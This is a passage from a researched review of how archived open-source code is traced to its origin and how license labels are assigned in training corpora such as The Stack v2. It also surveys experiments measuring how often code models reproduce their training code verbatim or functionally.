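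*SWHForest* (Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues, 2026) uses a still looser comparison that reduces each function or class to its grammatical structure and ignores the names and values in it. The researchers sampled 100,000 Python and JavaScript files and looked at structures that occurred more than a hundred times. Of the functions and classes with those structures, 73 percent differed in names or values, so an exact comparison would have missed them. But all 60 such pairs that the researchers examined by hand were routine code that programmers write over and over. A shared structure is therefore much weaker evidence of a common ancestor than a shared hash.

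### From files to one graph

Git also hashes directories, computing each hash from a list of the directory's entries with their names, permissions and hashes. A commit's hash covers the hash of the project's top directory, the hashes of the preceding commits, and the author, dates and message. Software Heritage extends the scheme to snapshots, which record all of a repository's branches at the time of a visit. These objects form a single graph, called a Merkle graph. If two projects contain the same directory of a thousand files, the archive stores it once and links both projects to it.

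Changing one byte in a file gives a new hash to the file, every directory above it, and the commit that records the change. Other files keep their hashes, so the archive can still identify them.

The graph also protects old records from later editing. Git lets the owner of a repository rewrite its history, but Marchezan and colleagues explain that a new visit by Software Heritage adds a snapshot and leaves the earlier ones in place. Software Heritage reports that researchers at Télécom Paris compared successive visits and found over 8.7 million destructive changes in more than 1.2 million repositories. Some of these changes altered the license. The archive can then show the earlier terms if a crawler visited before the change. When a commit is missing from World of Code, either the collection never included it or the owner removed it by rewriting the history. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten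 Away?* (2026) is a dataset that uses an independent historical record to distinguish these cases.

### How often the same file recurs

Rousseau and colleagues measured the archive as it stood in February 2018, when it held about 4 billion distinct files, nearly 1 billion commits and close to 50 million projects. The number of new files, counting each only at its first appearance, had doubled about every 22 months since the late 1990s. The number of new commits had doubled about every 30 months.

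The archive has since grown more slowly. It went from 4 billion files to 27 billion by December 2025, doubling about every 34 months. Programmers may be producing less new code than the old trend implied, or the crawlers may be falling behind, but the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

Commits dated before 2005 made up about 4 percent of the 2018 archive and contained about 1 percent of its distinct files. The true share of old code must be larger, because many old programs arrived in later uploads, and no date in the archive identifies them as old.

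Rousseau and colleagues took a random sample of about a million files and counted the commits that contained each one. More than 100,000 of the files were in over 100 commits, and thousands were in over 100,000. Across the whole archive, they counted 8.5 trillion occurrences, or roughly 2,100 per file. Small files recurred most. Many of a file's occurrences are in the same project, since a file that stays unchanged for 5,000 commits is part of all 5,000.

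He, Mockus and colleagues (2026) report in *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* that about 2.2 billion distinct files in World of Code, or 7.4 percent, occur in more than one project. An earlier study of over 4 million GitHub projects, which Rousseau and colleagues cite, found that almost 70 percent of the code consisted of exact copies. The two figures are compatible because the 7.4 percent figure counts each distinct file once, however many copies it has.

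### Finding the first occurrence

The links in the graph run from commits down to files. Finding the earliest commit that contains a file means following those links backward through an enormous number of paths. Rousseau and colleagues compared three ways to organize an index for this search, using the 38.2 million commits dated before 2005.

| Design | What it stores | Entries | How it finds the first occurrence |
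|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Every file in every commit | 654 billion | One lookup |
| Recursive | The graph's own links, reversed | 2.6 billion | A climb through all the enclosing directories |
| Compact | New material file by file, known directories as links | 19.3 billion | One lookup |

The compact design relies on a directory's hash changing only when its contents change. The software processes commits in date order and keeps a list of the directories it has already processed. Suppose a commit changes only the file src/net/tcp.c. Then net, src and the top directory have new hashes, while every other directory is already on the list. The software records each file directly inside the three new directories, with the commit and its date. For each known directory directly inside them, it adds a single link to the commit. It therefore lists a directory's files only once, however many later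 commits include that directory.

When a file first appears, its directory is always new too, so the file's first occurrence is always among the direct entries and the software only has to pick the earliest. An index of the entire 2018 archive would take an estimated 13 terabytes, which would fit on about $4,000 worth of solid-state disks. Building the test version took four months on one 16-core workstation.

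### First seen and first written

The index returns the earliest dated commit that the archive has collected. For a file written on GitHub in 2015, this is often the commit in which its author added it, but for legacy code it may be a stranger's upload many years later. Suppose a programmer posted a utility to Usenet in 1990 and a stranger uploaded it to GitHub in 2012. If someone else had added an identical copy to their own project in 2010, the index would return the commit from that project instead. But if the 2010 copy had DOS line endings, the index would treat the two files as unrelated and give each its own first occurrence.

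The date may also be false, because Git accepts whatever date it receives. Rousseau and colleagues found that 0.75 percent of the dataset had the date 1 January 1970, the zero point of Unix time, and another 0.1 percent had dates in the future. They attribute most of these to conversions between version control systems. Future dates do little harm in a search for the earliest copy, but a 1970 date is earlier than almost any other, so they excluded commits with that date from their comparison of designs.

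Plausible dates are harder to check than implausible ones, but some invented dates do no harm. Spinellis's guessed date for the Unix file u5.s is much closer to the truth than an ordinary upload date would be.

Software Heritage also records when its crawler found each repository. An uploader cannot forge that date, and it proves that the file existed by then. But no visit is earlier than July 2015, so for a file from 1990 the most trustworthy date is at least 25 years too late.

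Even for newer code, the earliest commit often needs correction. When a project deletes a branch, for example, a copy elsewhere that kept the branch can appear to be the original. He and colleagues therefore score and rank the candidate projects, based on whether the project owner's name resembles the commit author's, how many stars, forks and discussions the project has on GitHub, whether it is on a list of known original projects, and how old it was at the time of the commit. One author checked 502 results by hand and judged 89.5 percent correct. Of the 53 errors, 25 occurred because World of Code did not contain the original project and 11 because of false dates.

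The method would probably do worse on legacy code because the original is more likely to be missing, and an author who never used GitHub gets no points for activity there. He et al. also remove commits imported from Subversion that are dated before Git existed. This is sensible when most such dates are noise, but it can also discard genuine records from the 1990s. The people who copy files seldom record the missing source, and He et al. found that only 4.3 percent of copies had a documented origin.

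### CodeCommons

Software Heritage launched CodeCommons in early 2025 to attach license and author information to archived files, mainly for people who train models. The French government funds the project. The launch announcement, *CodeCommons* (Software Heritage, 2025), gives a duration of two years, while Di Cosmo's slides, *From Software Heritage to CodeCommons* (2026), give 32 months and a budget of 5 million euros.

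The plan is to work with AboutCode, which makes the license detector ScanCode, to run the tool on tens of billions of files. The project would also record each file's programming language, dependencies and known vulnerabilities, and build an "attribution graph" that links files to their original repositories, authors and discussions. Developers could then request a dataset by language and license, and compare a model's output with the code it came from. The Stack v2 already provides part of this on a smaller scale. Each file has SWHIDs, commit dates and the licenses ScanCode detected, as Gurioli and colleagues describe, but the listed repository is not always the original one.

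The results announced so far are mostly preparatory. In a test on a 10,000-core computing cluster in Grenoble, the software read 30,000 archived files per second and wrote 8,000, according to Software Heritage. At that speed, reading all 27 billion files once would take about ten days, before any analysis of their licenses. In November 2025, Software Heritage still described license detection and the search for similar code as goals. In a May 2026 talk, Di Cosmo reported the first prototypes of a search for code with similar meaning. He presented the attribution graph as part of the design, without a release. He called attribution of model output "challenging" and asked of training data, "who is the real owner of a source code file?"

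Work outside the project includes SWHForest, which Pennino and colleagues released in November 2026. It describes the structure of 52.1 million archived files and identifies each by its Git hash, so others can combine it with license data, but it adds no information about authors or commits. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that Hugging Face, the company that co-led The Stack, crawled GitHub directly for its latest update instead of using the archive.

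If someone other than the author uploaded a 1990 utility in 2012, an attribution graph built from existing commits would credit the uploader unless someone had corrected the record. All exact copies of a file share one identifier, so one carefully researched history in the archive could supply the right author for every copy, including those in a training corpus.

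## Audits of the code and licenses in training corpora

To compare a training corpus with an archive, an auditor needs a list of the corpus's files, which most companies that train models don't publish. BigCode, a research collaboration run by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, published one for its corpus The Stack v2, with an identifier for every file. Much of the evidence about the origins and licenses of training code therefore comes from this one corpus.

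### How BigCode built The Stack v2

In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe how they started from the Software Heritage archive as it stood on 6 September 2023 and took only the latest commit on the main branch of each GitHub repository. If someone deleted an author's notice from a file in 2015, the corpus has the file without the notice, even though an older commit in the same repository still has the notice.

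They then gave each file a license label. GitHub Archive, a public log of activity on GitHub, supplied a license for only about 3 percent of the repositories. For the other 96.93 percent, they ran ScanCode, the detector that CodeCommons also plans to use, on files whose names suggest they mention a license, such as LICENSE, MIT.txt or README.md. They applied each license it found to all files under the same path.

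Hugging Face used the same method for The Stack v3 in 2026, and its documentation explains the rules. A license file covers its own directory and every directory below it, so one in the top directory covers the whole repository. If several license files cover the same source file, all their licenses apply to it. The source file counts as permissive if it has at least one permissive license and no conflicting non-permissive license. If ScanCode found no license, the label is "no license".

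This rule can mislabel old code because ScanCode reads the license files and not the source files, and older programs often state their terms in a comment at the top of each source file. If someone other than the author uploads a 1993 program that has a GPL notice in such a comment but no license file, the program is labeled "no license". If the uploader adds an MIT license to the top directory, as GitHub offers to do for any new repository, the label becomes "permissive".

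In The Stack v2, BigCode included files with no license, which The Stack v1 had left out, and removed copyleft files. Lozhkov and colleagues explain that they were unsure how the community felt about training on copyleft code, and that there was relatively little of it. This choice is odd because the GPL permits copying on certain conditions, whereas code without a license comes with no permission at all.

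*The Stack* (2022) reports that the first version of the dataset mistakenly treated the MPL, LGPL and EPL, which are weak copyleft licenses, as permissive, and that BigCode learned of the mistake only after finishing its experiments. For version 1.1, BigCode switched to the Blue Oak Council's published ratings of permissive licenses and accepted 193 of the licenses listed.

### Which copy survives

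Next, BigCode removed near-duplicates. Its software splits each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and compares two files by their Jaccard similarity, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the files' sets of runs. Comparing every pair would take too long, so the software estimates the similarity from short signatures. Files with a similarity of about 0.7 or more count as duplicates, and the corpus keeps only one of them. For example, if a file has 1,000 different runs and 100 of them are in the author's header, a copy without the header has a similarity of about 0.9, and the corpus may keep only that copy.

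Among copies of a file, BigCode preferred the one from the repository with more stars and forks, and broke ties by choosing the latest commit. Someone tracing the file's origin would look for the earliest commit instead. Popularity is also a poor guide to origin. *Beyond Dependencies* (Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus, 2024) found that at least half of the files that projects copy from one another began in small or medium-sized projects.

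Removing copyleft repositories does not remove all copyleft code, because each copy of a file gets its license label from the files around it. If somebody copies a file from a GPL project into a project with an MIT license, a license filter removes the correctly labeled copy and keeps the mislabeled one.

Some later steps remove attribution that the files still contained. BigCode uses a model called StarPII to find names, e-mail addresses and usernames in source code and then redacts them. Unless copyright lines are exempt, this removes authors' names from their own notices. BigCode also kept plain text files only if they had names such as readme, notes or todo. A file called LICENSE.txt would therefore help to identify the licenses of nearby files but be excluded from the corpus.

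Lozhkov and colleagues gave the model some information about where code came from by putting the repository's name and the file paths in front of the code about half the time. But the name is that of the repository whose copy survived deduplication, which may not be where the code originated.

### How reliable license scanners are

ScanCode compares text with an index of more than 32,000 license texts and variants (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 2026). Evidence of its accuracy is limited. *The Software Heritage License Dataset (2022 Edition)* (2023) reports that the industry generally considers ScanCode the best tool, but could not cite an independent benchmark comparing it with other tools. *From One to Hundreds* (2020) cites a 2019 study in which ScanCode performed about as well as FOSSology, an older scanner, and gives a detection rate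 of over 83 percent.

World of Code has its own license detector, which matches each license file to the most similar known license. When its makers checked a sample by hand, about 87 percent of the matches it reported were right, and it found about 95 percent of the matches it should have found.

Even a perfect scanner could identify only the text of a license, not whether the person who added it had any right to license the code. The choice of files to scan also matters. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) cites work by Wolter and colleagues, who found that in about half of the GitHub projects they analyzed, the top-level license did not fully reflect the licenses inside the project.

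### What later corpora do differently

The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed training text, includes a stricter selection from The Stack v2. This subset, also called *Stack V2*, contains only code from openly licensed repositories, and if a repository has several licenses, all of them must be on the Blue Oak list. This removes the unlicensed code, but the selection relies on BigCode's license detection, so a GPL file in a repository with an MIT license can still get through.

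The Stack v3 also keeps files with no license. Its full version is more useful to an auditor than The Stack v2 because it retains near-duplicates and, according to Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, lists every repository in the crawl that contains a given blob. An auditor can therefore see the competing copies without consulting another archive. But the crawl didn't collect Git history, so the dataset can't show which copy came first.

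For the training version, Hugging Face changed the rule for choosing among duplicates. The new rule compares stars, then forks, then prefers a permissive license label to none, and finally prefers the repository created first. The last step is an improvement, but it applies only if the first three tie. If an author uploads an old program without a license and a stranger's copy has an MIT license and the same number of stars and forks, the rule keeps the stranger's copy. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that, while preparing this version, Hugging Face also found a bug that had made The Stack v2 discard more files than intended.

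### Matching The Stack v2 to World of Code

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, tested whether the repository The Stack v2 recorded for each file was the first to contain it. They looked up the hashes of 582,933,549 blobs from the dataset in World of Code, which held over 26 billion blobs. If a blob occurred in more than one project, they took the project with the earliest commit as its origin. If that project differed from the one The Stack v2 recorded, they also compared the licenses.

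About 90.3 million blobs, or 15.5 percent, occurred in more than one project. For 60.9 million of these, or 67.4 percent, the recorded project was not the earliest one. (The paper's summary of findings misprints this as 64.4 percent.) The license category also differed for 22.5 million of the 60.9 million, or 36.9 percent. The full breakdown of the 60.9 million is:

| License in The Stack v2 | License of the earliest project found | Blobs |
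|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26,604,621 |
| Permissive | Permissive | 11,806,107 |
| Permissive | None | 10,257,891 |
| None | Permissive | 9,309,959 |
| None | Restrictive | 1,868,500 |
| Permissive | Restrictive | 1,024,095 |

The last two rows add up to 2,892,595 blobs that trace back to a project with a restrictive license such as the GPL. That is about 0.5 percent of the blobs in the audit. In a smaller, more heavily deduplicated version of the corpus with 87 million blobs, the same calculation gives 285,991, or about 0.3 percent.

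Half a percent is a better measure than 67.4 percent of how well BigCode's copyleft filter worked. Unlicensed code is a larger problem. About 36.9 million blobs with a different origin, or 6.3 percent of the total, trace back to a project for which World of Code found no license. The Stack v2 labels 10.3 million of those blobs as permissive.

The larger figures matter more for attribution. Hugging Face's *Terms of Use for The Stack v2* require users to follow the original licenses, including their attribution clauses, and provide provenance information for each file to help them do so. Users who relied on it would credit a project other than the earliest known one for about 10 percent of the blobs. A complaint on the dataset's page, *Legal issue(s)*, argues that the corpus itself breaks the licenses by not preserving the notices.

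Which part of The Stack v2 the 583 million blobs represent is not entirely clear. Jahanshahi and Mockus call them the full version, but also quote a description of the dataset as having over 3 billion files. The smaller version should be a subset of the full one, yet they found that the two lists overlapped by only 26 percent. It is therefore safest to apply their percentages only to the lists they examined.

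Jahanshahi and Mockus also found that, in a sample, about 62 percent of the blobs were the first version of a file, and nearly 95 percent of those had no later version. They suggest that code nobody has modified is probably little used and of low quality. That may be true of abandoned student assignments, but a 1991 utility that its author improved for ten years would also appear unmodified if somebody uploaded only the finished version.

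### How errors affect the figures

The earliest commit may be an import, as with a program from an old FTP archive. If a stranger's upload is the only copy on GitHub, the program's files do not count as copied, which makes the 15.5 percent too low. If there are two uploads and The Stack v2 recorded the earlier one, the audit counts that origin as correct, which makes the 67.4 percent too low. Falsely early dates raise the 67.4 percent, though He and colleagues found that they caused errors less often than missing originals did.

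About 2.5 percent of the blobs, or roughly 15 million, had no commit in World of Code. That is five times as many as Jahanshahi and Mockus traced to a restrictive license, though they consider the gap minor.

Exact hashes also miss every edited copy, so Jahanshahi and colleagues describe counts of identical files as a lower bound on copying. The undercount should be worst for old code, whose copies often differ only in line endings or an `$Id$` line. Modern code also has an error in the other direction, because tools that set up new web projects write the same starter files into thousands of repositories, and the first of those repositories is not the source of the files. Such files inflate the share of files with a wrong origin, though few of them are legacy code.

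The license comparison is less certain than the comparison of origins. Jahanshahi and Mockus gave each blob the license of the whole project it came from, though they acknowledge that individual files may have their own licenses. If a GPL game includes a permissively licensed compression library, and the game's repository is the earliest in World of Code to contain that library, every file in the library counts as restrictive, which makes the 2.9 million figure too high. A GPL file inside an otherwise permissive project makes the figure too low. Both errors are likely with old programs, which often included other people's libraries as source code.

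World of Code's license map introduces another error because, as Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus explain, it covers only files with "license" in their path. GNU projects traditionally put the text of the GPL in a file called COPYING. A project whose only license file is COPYING appears to have no license, so some of the 10.3 million blobs in the table's third row may be copyleft code. This makes the count of restrictive origins too low, especially among older projects.

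The 2.9 million figure is therefore an estimate that could be too high or too low. For legacy code it is probably too low, since missing originals, altered copies and overlooked COPYING files can cause restrictive licenses to be missed. Jahanshahi and Mockus do not report results for old files separately, so this cannot be checked from their results.

### Copying between projects

Most of the wrong origins in The Stack v2 result from copying done long before anyone collected training data. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus measured this copying in a June 2026 study of World of Code as it stood in March 2024. They found about 1.8 billion pairs of projects in which one contained at least one file that had appeared earlier in the other.

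The study rated the legal risk of each pair by comparing the two projects' licenses. For example, copying between permissive projects counts as no issue, while copying from a GPL project to a permissive one is high risk, as is any copying from a project with no license. If a project had several licenses, the published results use the least risky combination.

Among pairs that shared at least ten files, 39.4 percent, or about 82 million, were high risk. With a threshold of one shared file, the share rises to 55 percent. These figures measure only potential noncompliance. In about 35 million of the 82 million pairs, neither project had a license, which is a different situation from GPL code in a commercial product. The license map probably also inflates the figure, since two GPL projects that use COPYING files would appear to have no licenses.

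However, the rating is too lenient for attribution, because the researchers compared only license types. If a programmer copied ten files from one MIT project to another and deleted the author's name from all of them, the copying would still count as "no issue".

Companies often check licenses by examining a project's declared dependencies, the packages it tells a package manager to install. Jahanshahi and colleagues tested how much of the copying such a check would reveal. In 1,396 (2.43 percent) of the 57,341 high-risk pairs they sampled, the later project imported a package that the earlier one exported. The sample gives extra weight to rare license combinations, but the rate was below 5 percent for every combination.

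The test covered eleven languages, including Java, Python and Perl, but not C or C++. Pairs of C projects could hardly have produced a match, so the 2.43 percent figure is somewhat too low for the sample as a whole. The test doesn't help with old C code, because C programmers have traditionally copied a library's source files into their own projects, and a dependency list would not show those copies.

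### Copyleft code in other corpora

Developers of early code models did even less to keep copyleft code out of their training data. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) reports that only InCoder's developers had tried to avoid it. CodeBERT and CodeT5 were trained on CodeSearchNet, a dataset that contains copyleft code, and several other models were trained on The Pile, a large text collection that includes similar code from GitHub.

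In a broader survey, Katzy and colleagues (2024) listed 53 models trained on code files and analyzed the datasets behind them. Their main result, as summarized in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025), was that every dataset had license inconsistencies, even though the builders had selected the code by repository license.

Katzy and colleagues found that 38 million of 514 million files, or about 7 percent, were exact duplicates of code under strong copyleft licenses such as the GPL. This is much higher than the 0.5 percent from The Stack v2, but the two figures measure different things. A duplicate shows that the same file also exists under a copyleft license, but not where the file first appeared. Developers may lawfully copy an MIT-licensed file into a GPL project, and that file would then match too.

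The comments at the top of the files are better evidence. Katzy and colleagues extracted 171 million of them. About 16 million placed the file under a copyleft license, and another 11 million discouraged unauthorized copying. Because these terms are in the file itself, it doesn't matter which repository had the file first. A scanner that read only files with names like LICENSE would miss all of these comments. An old program is most likely to state its terms in these comments, so reading them would improve the labeling method.

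### Notices that disappear along the way

Jewitt and colleagues followed license notices from datasets to the models trained on them and then to applications that use the models. Their February 2026 audit covers datasets of all kinds on Hugging Face, not only code. They first checked whether datasets, models and applications labeled MIT, Apache or BSD came with the full license text and a copyright notice, as these licenses call for. Only 23 of 1,015 datasets and 132 of 4,077 models had both, compared with 74.2 percent of GitHub applications.

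Developers can't pass on a notice they never received. For example, the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 907 applications in the audit use, is labeled Apache but doesn't include the license text. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that the difference between GitHub and Hugging Face comes from the platforms' design. GitHub displays a project as a list of files, where people expect to find a LICENSE file, whereas Hugging Face asks uploaders to enter the license as a line of metadata.

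They then took the few datasets and models with complete notices and searched for the same notices further down the chain. Of 58 links from a dataset to a model, 16 (27.6 percent) preserved the dataset's notice. Of 2,104 links from a model to an application, 121 (5.8 percent) preserved the model's notice.

The first sample is very small, with only 58 links. If the links were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 18 and 40 percent, but many of them must start from the same few datasets, which makes the rate even less certain. The search also required the wording of the notice to match, apart from punctuation and capital letters, so a model page that credited a dataset with a link and a thank-you would count as a loss. The second sample is large enough to show that applications rarely keep a model's notice, though it too comes from a small group of unusually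 careful publishers.

Even a perfect score in this audit would do little to ensure attribution for legacy code. The notice that Jewitt and colleagues traced belongs to the dataset as a whole and usually names whoever compiled it, so a model could reproduce it exactly without crediting any of the programmers whose files are in the dataset.

### Corpora that nobody outside can audit

All of these audits depend on the builders publishing their data. Lozhkov and colleagues point out that the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini disclosed no details of their training data, and that the developers of Code Llama and DeepSeekCoder released the weights but not the training data. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* could not establish whether Codex, the model behind the original Copilot, was trained on copyleft code, although many people assumed so from its output.

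Disclosure of training data is rare even on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Jewitt and colleagues found that 136,890 (7.1 percent) of the 1,922,385 models there in August 2025 named a training dataset in their metadata. A dataset's name also gives much less information than a list of its files.

The results for The Stack v2 can't be applied to commercial models, because a company with a large legal department may filter by license more carefully than BigCode did, or it may not filter by license at all. Ordinary tools for finding copied code compare two texts, so they can't be used without the training data. *Trained Without My Consent* (2024) instead proposes a classifier that uses a model's responses to estimate whether the model was trained on a particular program.

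## Experiments on what models reproduce from training code

Researchers have to examine a model's output to find out whether it can reproduce a file, because an audit can show only that the file was in the training corpus. They have been running such tests since 2021, mostly on open models whose training data they can search.

### How to measure memorization

Memorization is a property of a model's weights, but nobody can observe it directly in them. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) therefore distinguishes memorization from extraction, its observable consequence. Someone may be able to extract memorized training data by making the model output it. Whether a model that has memorized code is legally a copy of that code is a separate question.

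In the usual experiment, a researcher gives the model the first part of a passage from a training file, lets it generate the rest, and compares the output with the real continuation. Most experiments use greedy decoding, which always chooses the token with the highest predicted probability. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) call a string k-extractable if it occurs in the training data and the model produces it when given the k tokens before it. Other researchers also accept near matches, which they often measure with BLEU, a score based on how many runs of one to four tokens two texts share.

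A match alone doesn't prove memorization, because some code is easy to predict. Any Python programmer can complete `if __name__ ==` without having seen the particular file. The counterfactual definition deals with this by adding a second model. Suppose that a training file contains the prefix p followed by the continuation x. The target model trained on the file, and the reference model trained on the same data without it. Both receive p, and their outputs are x_T and x_R. The target has counterfactually memorized x if

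SIM(x, x_T) ≥ τ and SIM(x, x_R) < τ,

where SIM is a similarity score and τ is the threshold for a match. Training a large model again for every file would be far too expensive, so in practice researchers look for a model that can stand in for the reference.

### Early results from Copilot and CodeGen

GitHub had access to Copilot's training data for its 2021 study. Nearly 300 employees had used the tool in their daily work and received 453,780 Python suggestions over 396 user weeks (weeks in which one person used Copilot with Python). An automated search found 473 suggestions that shared at least 60 consecutive "words" (about six lines) with the training code, counting punctuation marks as words and ignoring spaces and line breaks. GitHub's researcher reviewed these by hand and removed repeats of the same suggestion, long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and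 routine ways of doing common tasks. The study calls the remaining 41 "recitations."

Copilot recited code in about one suggestion in 11,000, or once per user every ten weeks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks. At that rate, a company with a hundred Python programmers would get about ten recitations a week. The true rate of copying was probably higher, because the search would miss any shorter passage and many longer ones in which Copilot had changed a variable name. Recitations mostly occurred near the beginning of a file, where Copilot had little context. GitHub later changed the tool to require a minimum amount of code before it makes suggestions. Ronacher's prompt for the Quake III function also gave Copilot little context.

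Al-Kaswan and his coauthors tried to extract code deliberately. They took random spans of 150 tokens from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub. They gave the first 100 tokens of each span to CodeGen-2B-Mono, an open code model from Salesforce with about two billion parameters, and kept 1,000 spans for which it correctly produced the last 50. They then tested whether a range of models could produce those last 50 tokens when given only the 50 tokens just before them.

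The largest CodeGen model exactly reproduced 47.1 percent of 1,000 duplicated passages that a smaller CodeGen model had already reproduced from a longer prompt of 100 tokens. Because the passages were selected this way, the figure does not measure the share of all training code that CodeGen can reproduce. The smaller model completed only 30.3 percent of the same passages from 50 tokens. A model with a low extraction rate may therefore have memorized the code but been given too short a prompt.

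CodeGen comes in two main versions. The Multi models trained on several programming languages, and the Mono models continued from there with Python alone. The exact-match rates were:

| Parameters | CodeGen-Multi | CodeGen-Mono |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 2 billion | 20.4% | 30.3% |
| 6 billion | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| 16 billion | 29.7% | 47.1% |

Larger models memorized more, and so did models with more training on Python. Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that the Mono models may have seen the same file in three separate stages of training. Memorization also depended partly on how recently a model had seen the material. A CodeGen model trained mainly on English text reproduced 57.5 percent of a similar set of English passages, but its rate fell to 31.0 percent after training on code and to 20.2 percent after further training on Python.

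### What a reference model adds

Neither of these studies had a reference model. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) found substitutes among the intermediate versions that some developers had published. For OLMo-3, an open model with versions of 32 and 7 billion parameters, the reference is the model at the end of its main training, and the target is the same model after further training on a corpus named Dolmino. For StarCoder, BigCode's earlier code model, the reference is StarCoderBase, and the target is the version that BigCode trained further on 35 billion tokens of Python, going through them about twice. For CrystalCoder, the fourth model, the reference is an earlier checkpoint, and the target is the final version.

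The researchers took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the data in the later stage. A language model selected those with "meaningful logic", such as hard-coded business rules, that the author might reasonably want to protect. They collected 5,000 functions per dataset, except for Rust and Go, where fewer qualified. Each model received the function's signature (the line with its name and parameters) and up to 250 tokens of context. The researchers left out the docstring, the comment that describes what a function does, because a capable model could write the function from a description. They counted a BLEU score of 0.75 or more as a near-verbatim match.

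CraneCode, a set of cleaned and rewritten Python code within Dolmino, shows why the reference model matters. OLMo-3-32B reproduced 1.6 percent of CraneCode's functions near-verbatim, but the reference model, which had not yet trained on them, reproduced 1.2 percent. Only 0.5 percent met the counterfactual definition. In a sample of 5,000 functions, OLMo-3-32B matched about 80 and the reference about 60. About 55 of these were the same, leaving about 25 that only OLMo-3-32B reproduced. Without a reference model, the reported rate would have been about three times as high. Across all the models and datasets, the counterfactual rate was between 0.3 and 1.0 percent.

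The 55 functions that both models could produce may not all be easy to guess. Meeus and colleagues suggest that the reference model may have memorized nearly identical code from its own training data. This seriously limits the method for code that exists in many copies. If the Quake III function is in a thousand training files, removing one file makes no difference, so the model has not counterfactually memorized any of them. The method can show that a model learned something from a particular file, but researchers would have to remove every copy to test whether the model learned the function from its training data at all.

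### Code that behaves the same but reads differently

A model can also reproduce a function's behavior with different code. Meeus and colleagues call this functional memorization. It requires that the target model's version behave like the original without being a near-verbatim match, and that the reference model's version behave differently.

To compare behavior, the researchers had to run each function outside its original project, which is difficult because the function may need a database connection or an object that no longer exists. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a working environment for each function, with substitutes for whatever was missing, and to write ten test inputs. The agent then ran the original and both models' versions on each input and recorded everything observable, including return values, errors, printed text and changes to files. Functional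 similarity is the fraction of inputs for which two versions gave identical results, and a match required at least 0.8. The researchers discarded a test unless at least eight inputs ran successfully, covered 80 percent of the function's lines and produced at least two different results. About 90 percent of the functions passed this check, compared with 12.8 percent without an agent.

OLMo-3-32B functionally memorized 1.0 to 3.4 percent of the functions, compared with 0.7 to 2.8 percent for its smaller version and 0.3 to 0.5 percent for StarCoder and CrystalCoder. In one example, the original function contains hard-coded values for specific cities. The target model wrote a completely restructured function, with a BLEU score of only 0.26, that gave the same results as the original on 80 percent of the inputs, while the reference model's function matched on none.

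Textual and behavioral comparisons mostly flag different functions. Textual comparison missed 92.2 percent of the functions that the execution tests flagged, and 66.9 percent of the functions with closely matching text behaved differently from the original, often because the match was in boilerplate or comments. Since copyright doesn't cover a program's method, a functional match is weaker evidence of a license violation than a textual one. It still matters for provenance because it shows that the model learned something from code whose author would be very hard to identify from the output.

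These percentages apply to functions that a language model selected for their distinctive logic, and the rate for ordinary code could be higher or lower. The earlier checkpoints are also imperfect references. Between the reference and target checkpoints, OLMo-3 trained on much more than the sampled functions, so some of the apparent memorization could be improved programming skill, as the researchers acknowledge. The comparison also likely misses some memorization, because one of the datasets, Stack-Edu, appears in OLMo-3's earlier training too, and the reference had therefore already been trained on some of the functions.

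### Recent commercial models

Code written after a model's training cutoff is another control, since the model cannot have trained on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a test in which models continued a hunk, a block of changed lines from a repository, from its first 40 percent. A continuation counted as near-verbatim if its similarity was at least 0.9. Claude Opus 5.5 produced near-verbatim continuations for 19.2 percent of the hunks, Claude Fable 5 for 15.1 percent, and Claude Opus 5 for 14.1 percent of the hunks it did not refuse to continue. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models had rates of 1.7 to 9.7 percent, but they scored almost the same, 1.5 to 9.0 percent, on code from the same repositories written after their cutoffs. Their matches may therefore reflect only good prediction, whereas the three Claude models' rates are well above that level.

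*E2E-SWE* (2026) measured copying at the scale of whole programs. Coding agents received specifications for 186 public GitHub repositories and built each codebase from scratch. The paper reports the share of 12-token runs in the agent's code that also occur in the original repository. For Claude Fable 5, this share exceeded half on 30 tasks and three quarters on 13, with a maximum of 98 percent. There was no reference model, and a detailed specification can lead two programmers toward the same names and structure. But Claude Sonnet 5 worked from the same specifications and exceeded half on only two tasks, so the specifications alone can't explain Fable's overlap. High overlap also didn't guarantee that the program worked.

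Some recent models reproduce much more in these tests than the 1 percent or less that Meeus and colleagues found in open models. The figures aren't directly comparable, because 40 percent of a passage gives a model more help than just a function's signature and some context.

### The effect of copies

Every study that has looked at duplication has found that it increases memorization. Of the 41 passages that Copilot recited, 35 appeared in more than a hundred training files, and the rest in at least ten. The most extreme case was the text of the GNU General Public License, which had appeared over 700,000 times in its training data and which Copilot suggested for an empty file. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) likewise found that models were more likely to output fragments that occurred more often in their training data.

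Meeus and colleagues counted near-duplicates in OLMo-3's Dolmino corpus. Python functions that the model reproduced almost verbatim had an average of 4.76 textual near-duplicates, compared with 0.22 for functions it didn't reproduce. Functional memorization was instead associated with the number of functions with similar meaning but different text, which averaged 83 for functionally memorized functions and 14 for the comparison group. A programmer who rewrites an old routine in their own style can thus help a model learn it without adding a copy that ordinary deduplication would detect.

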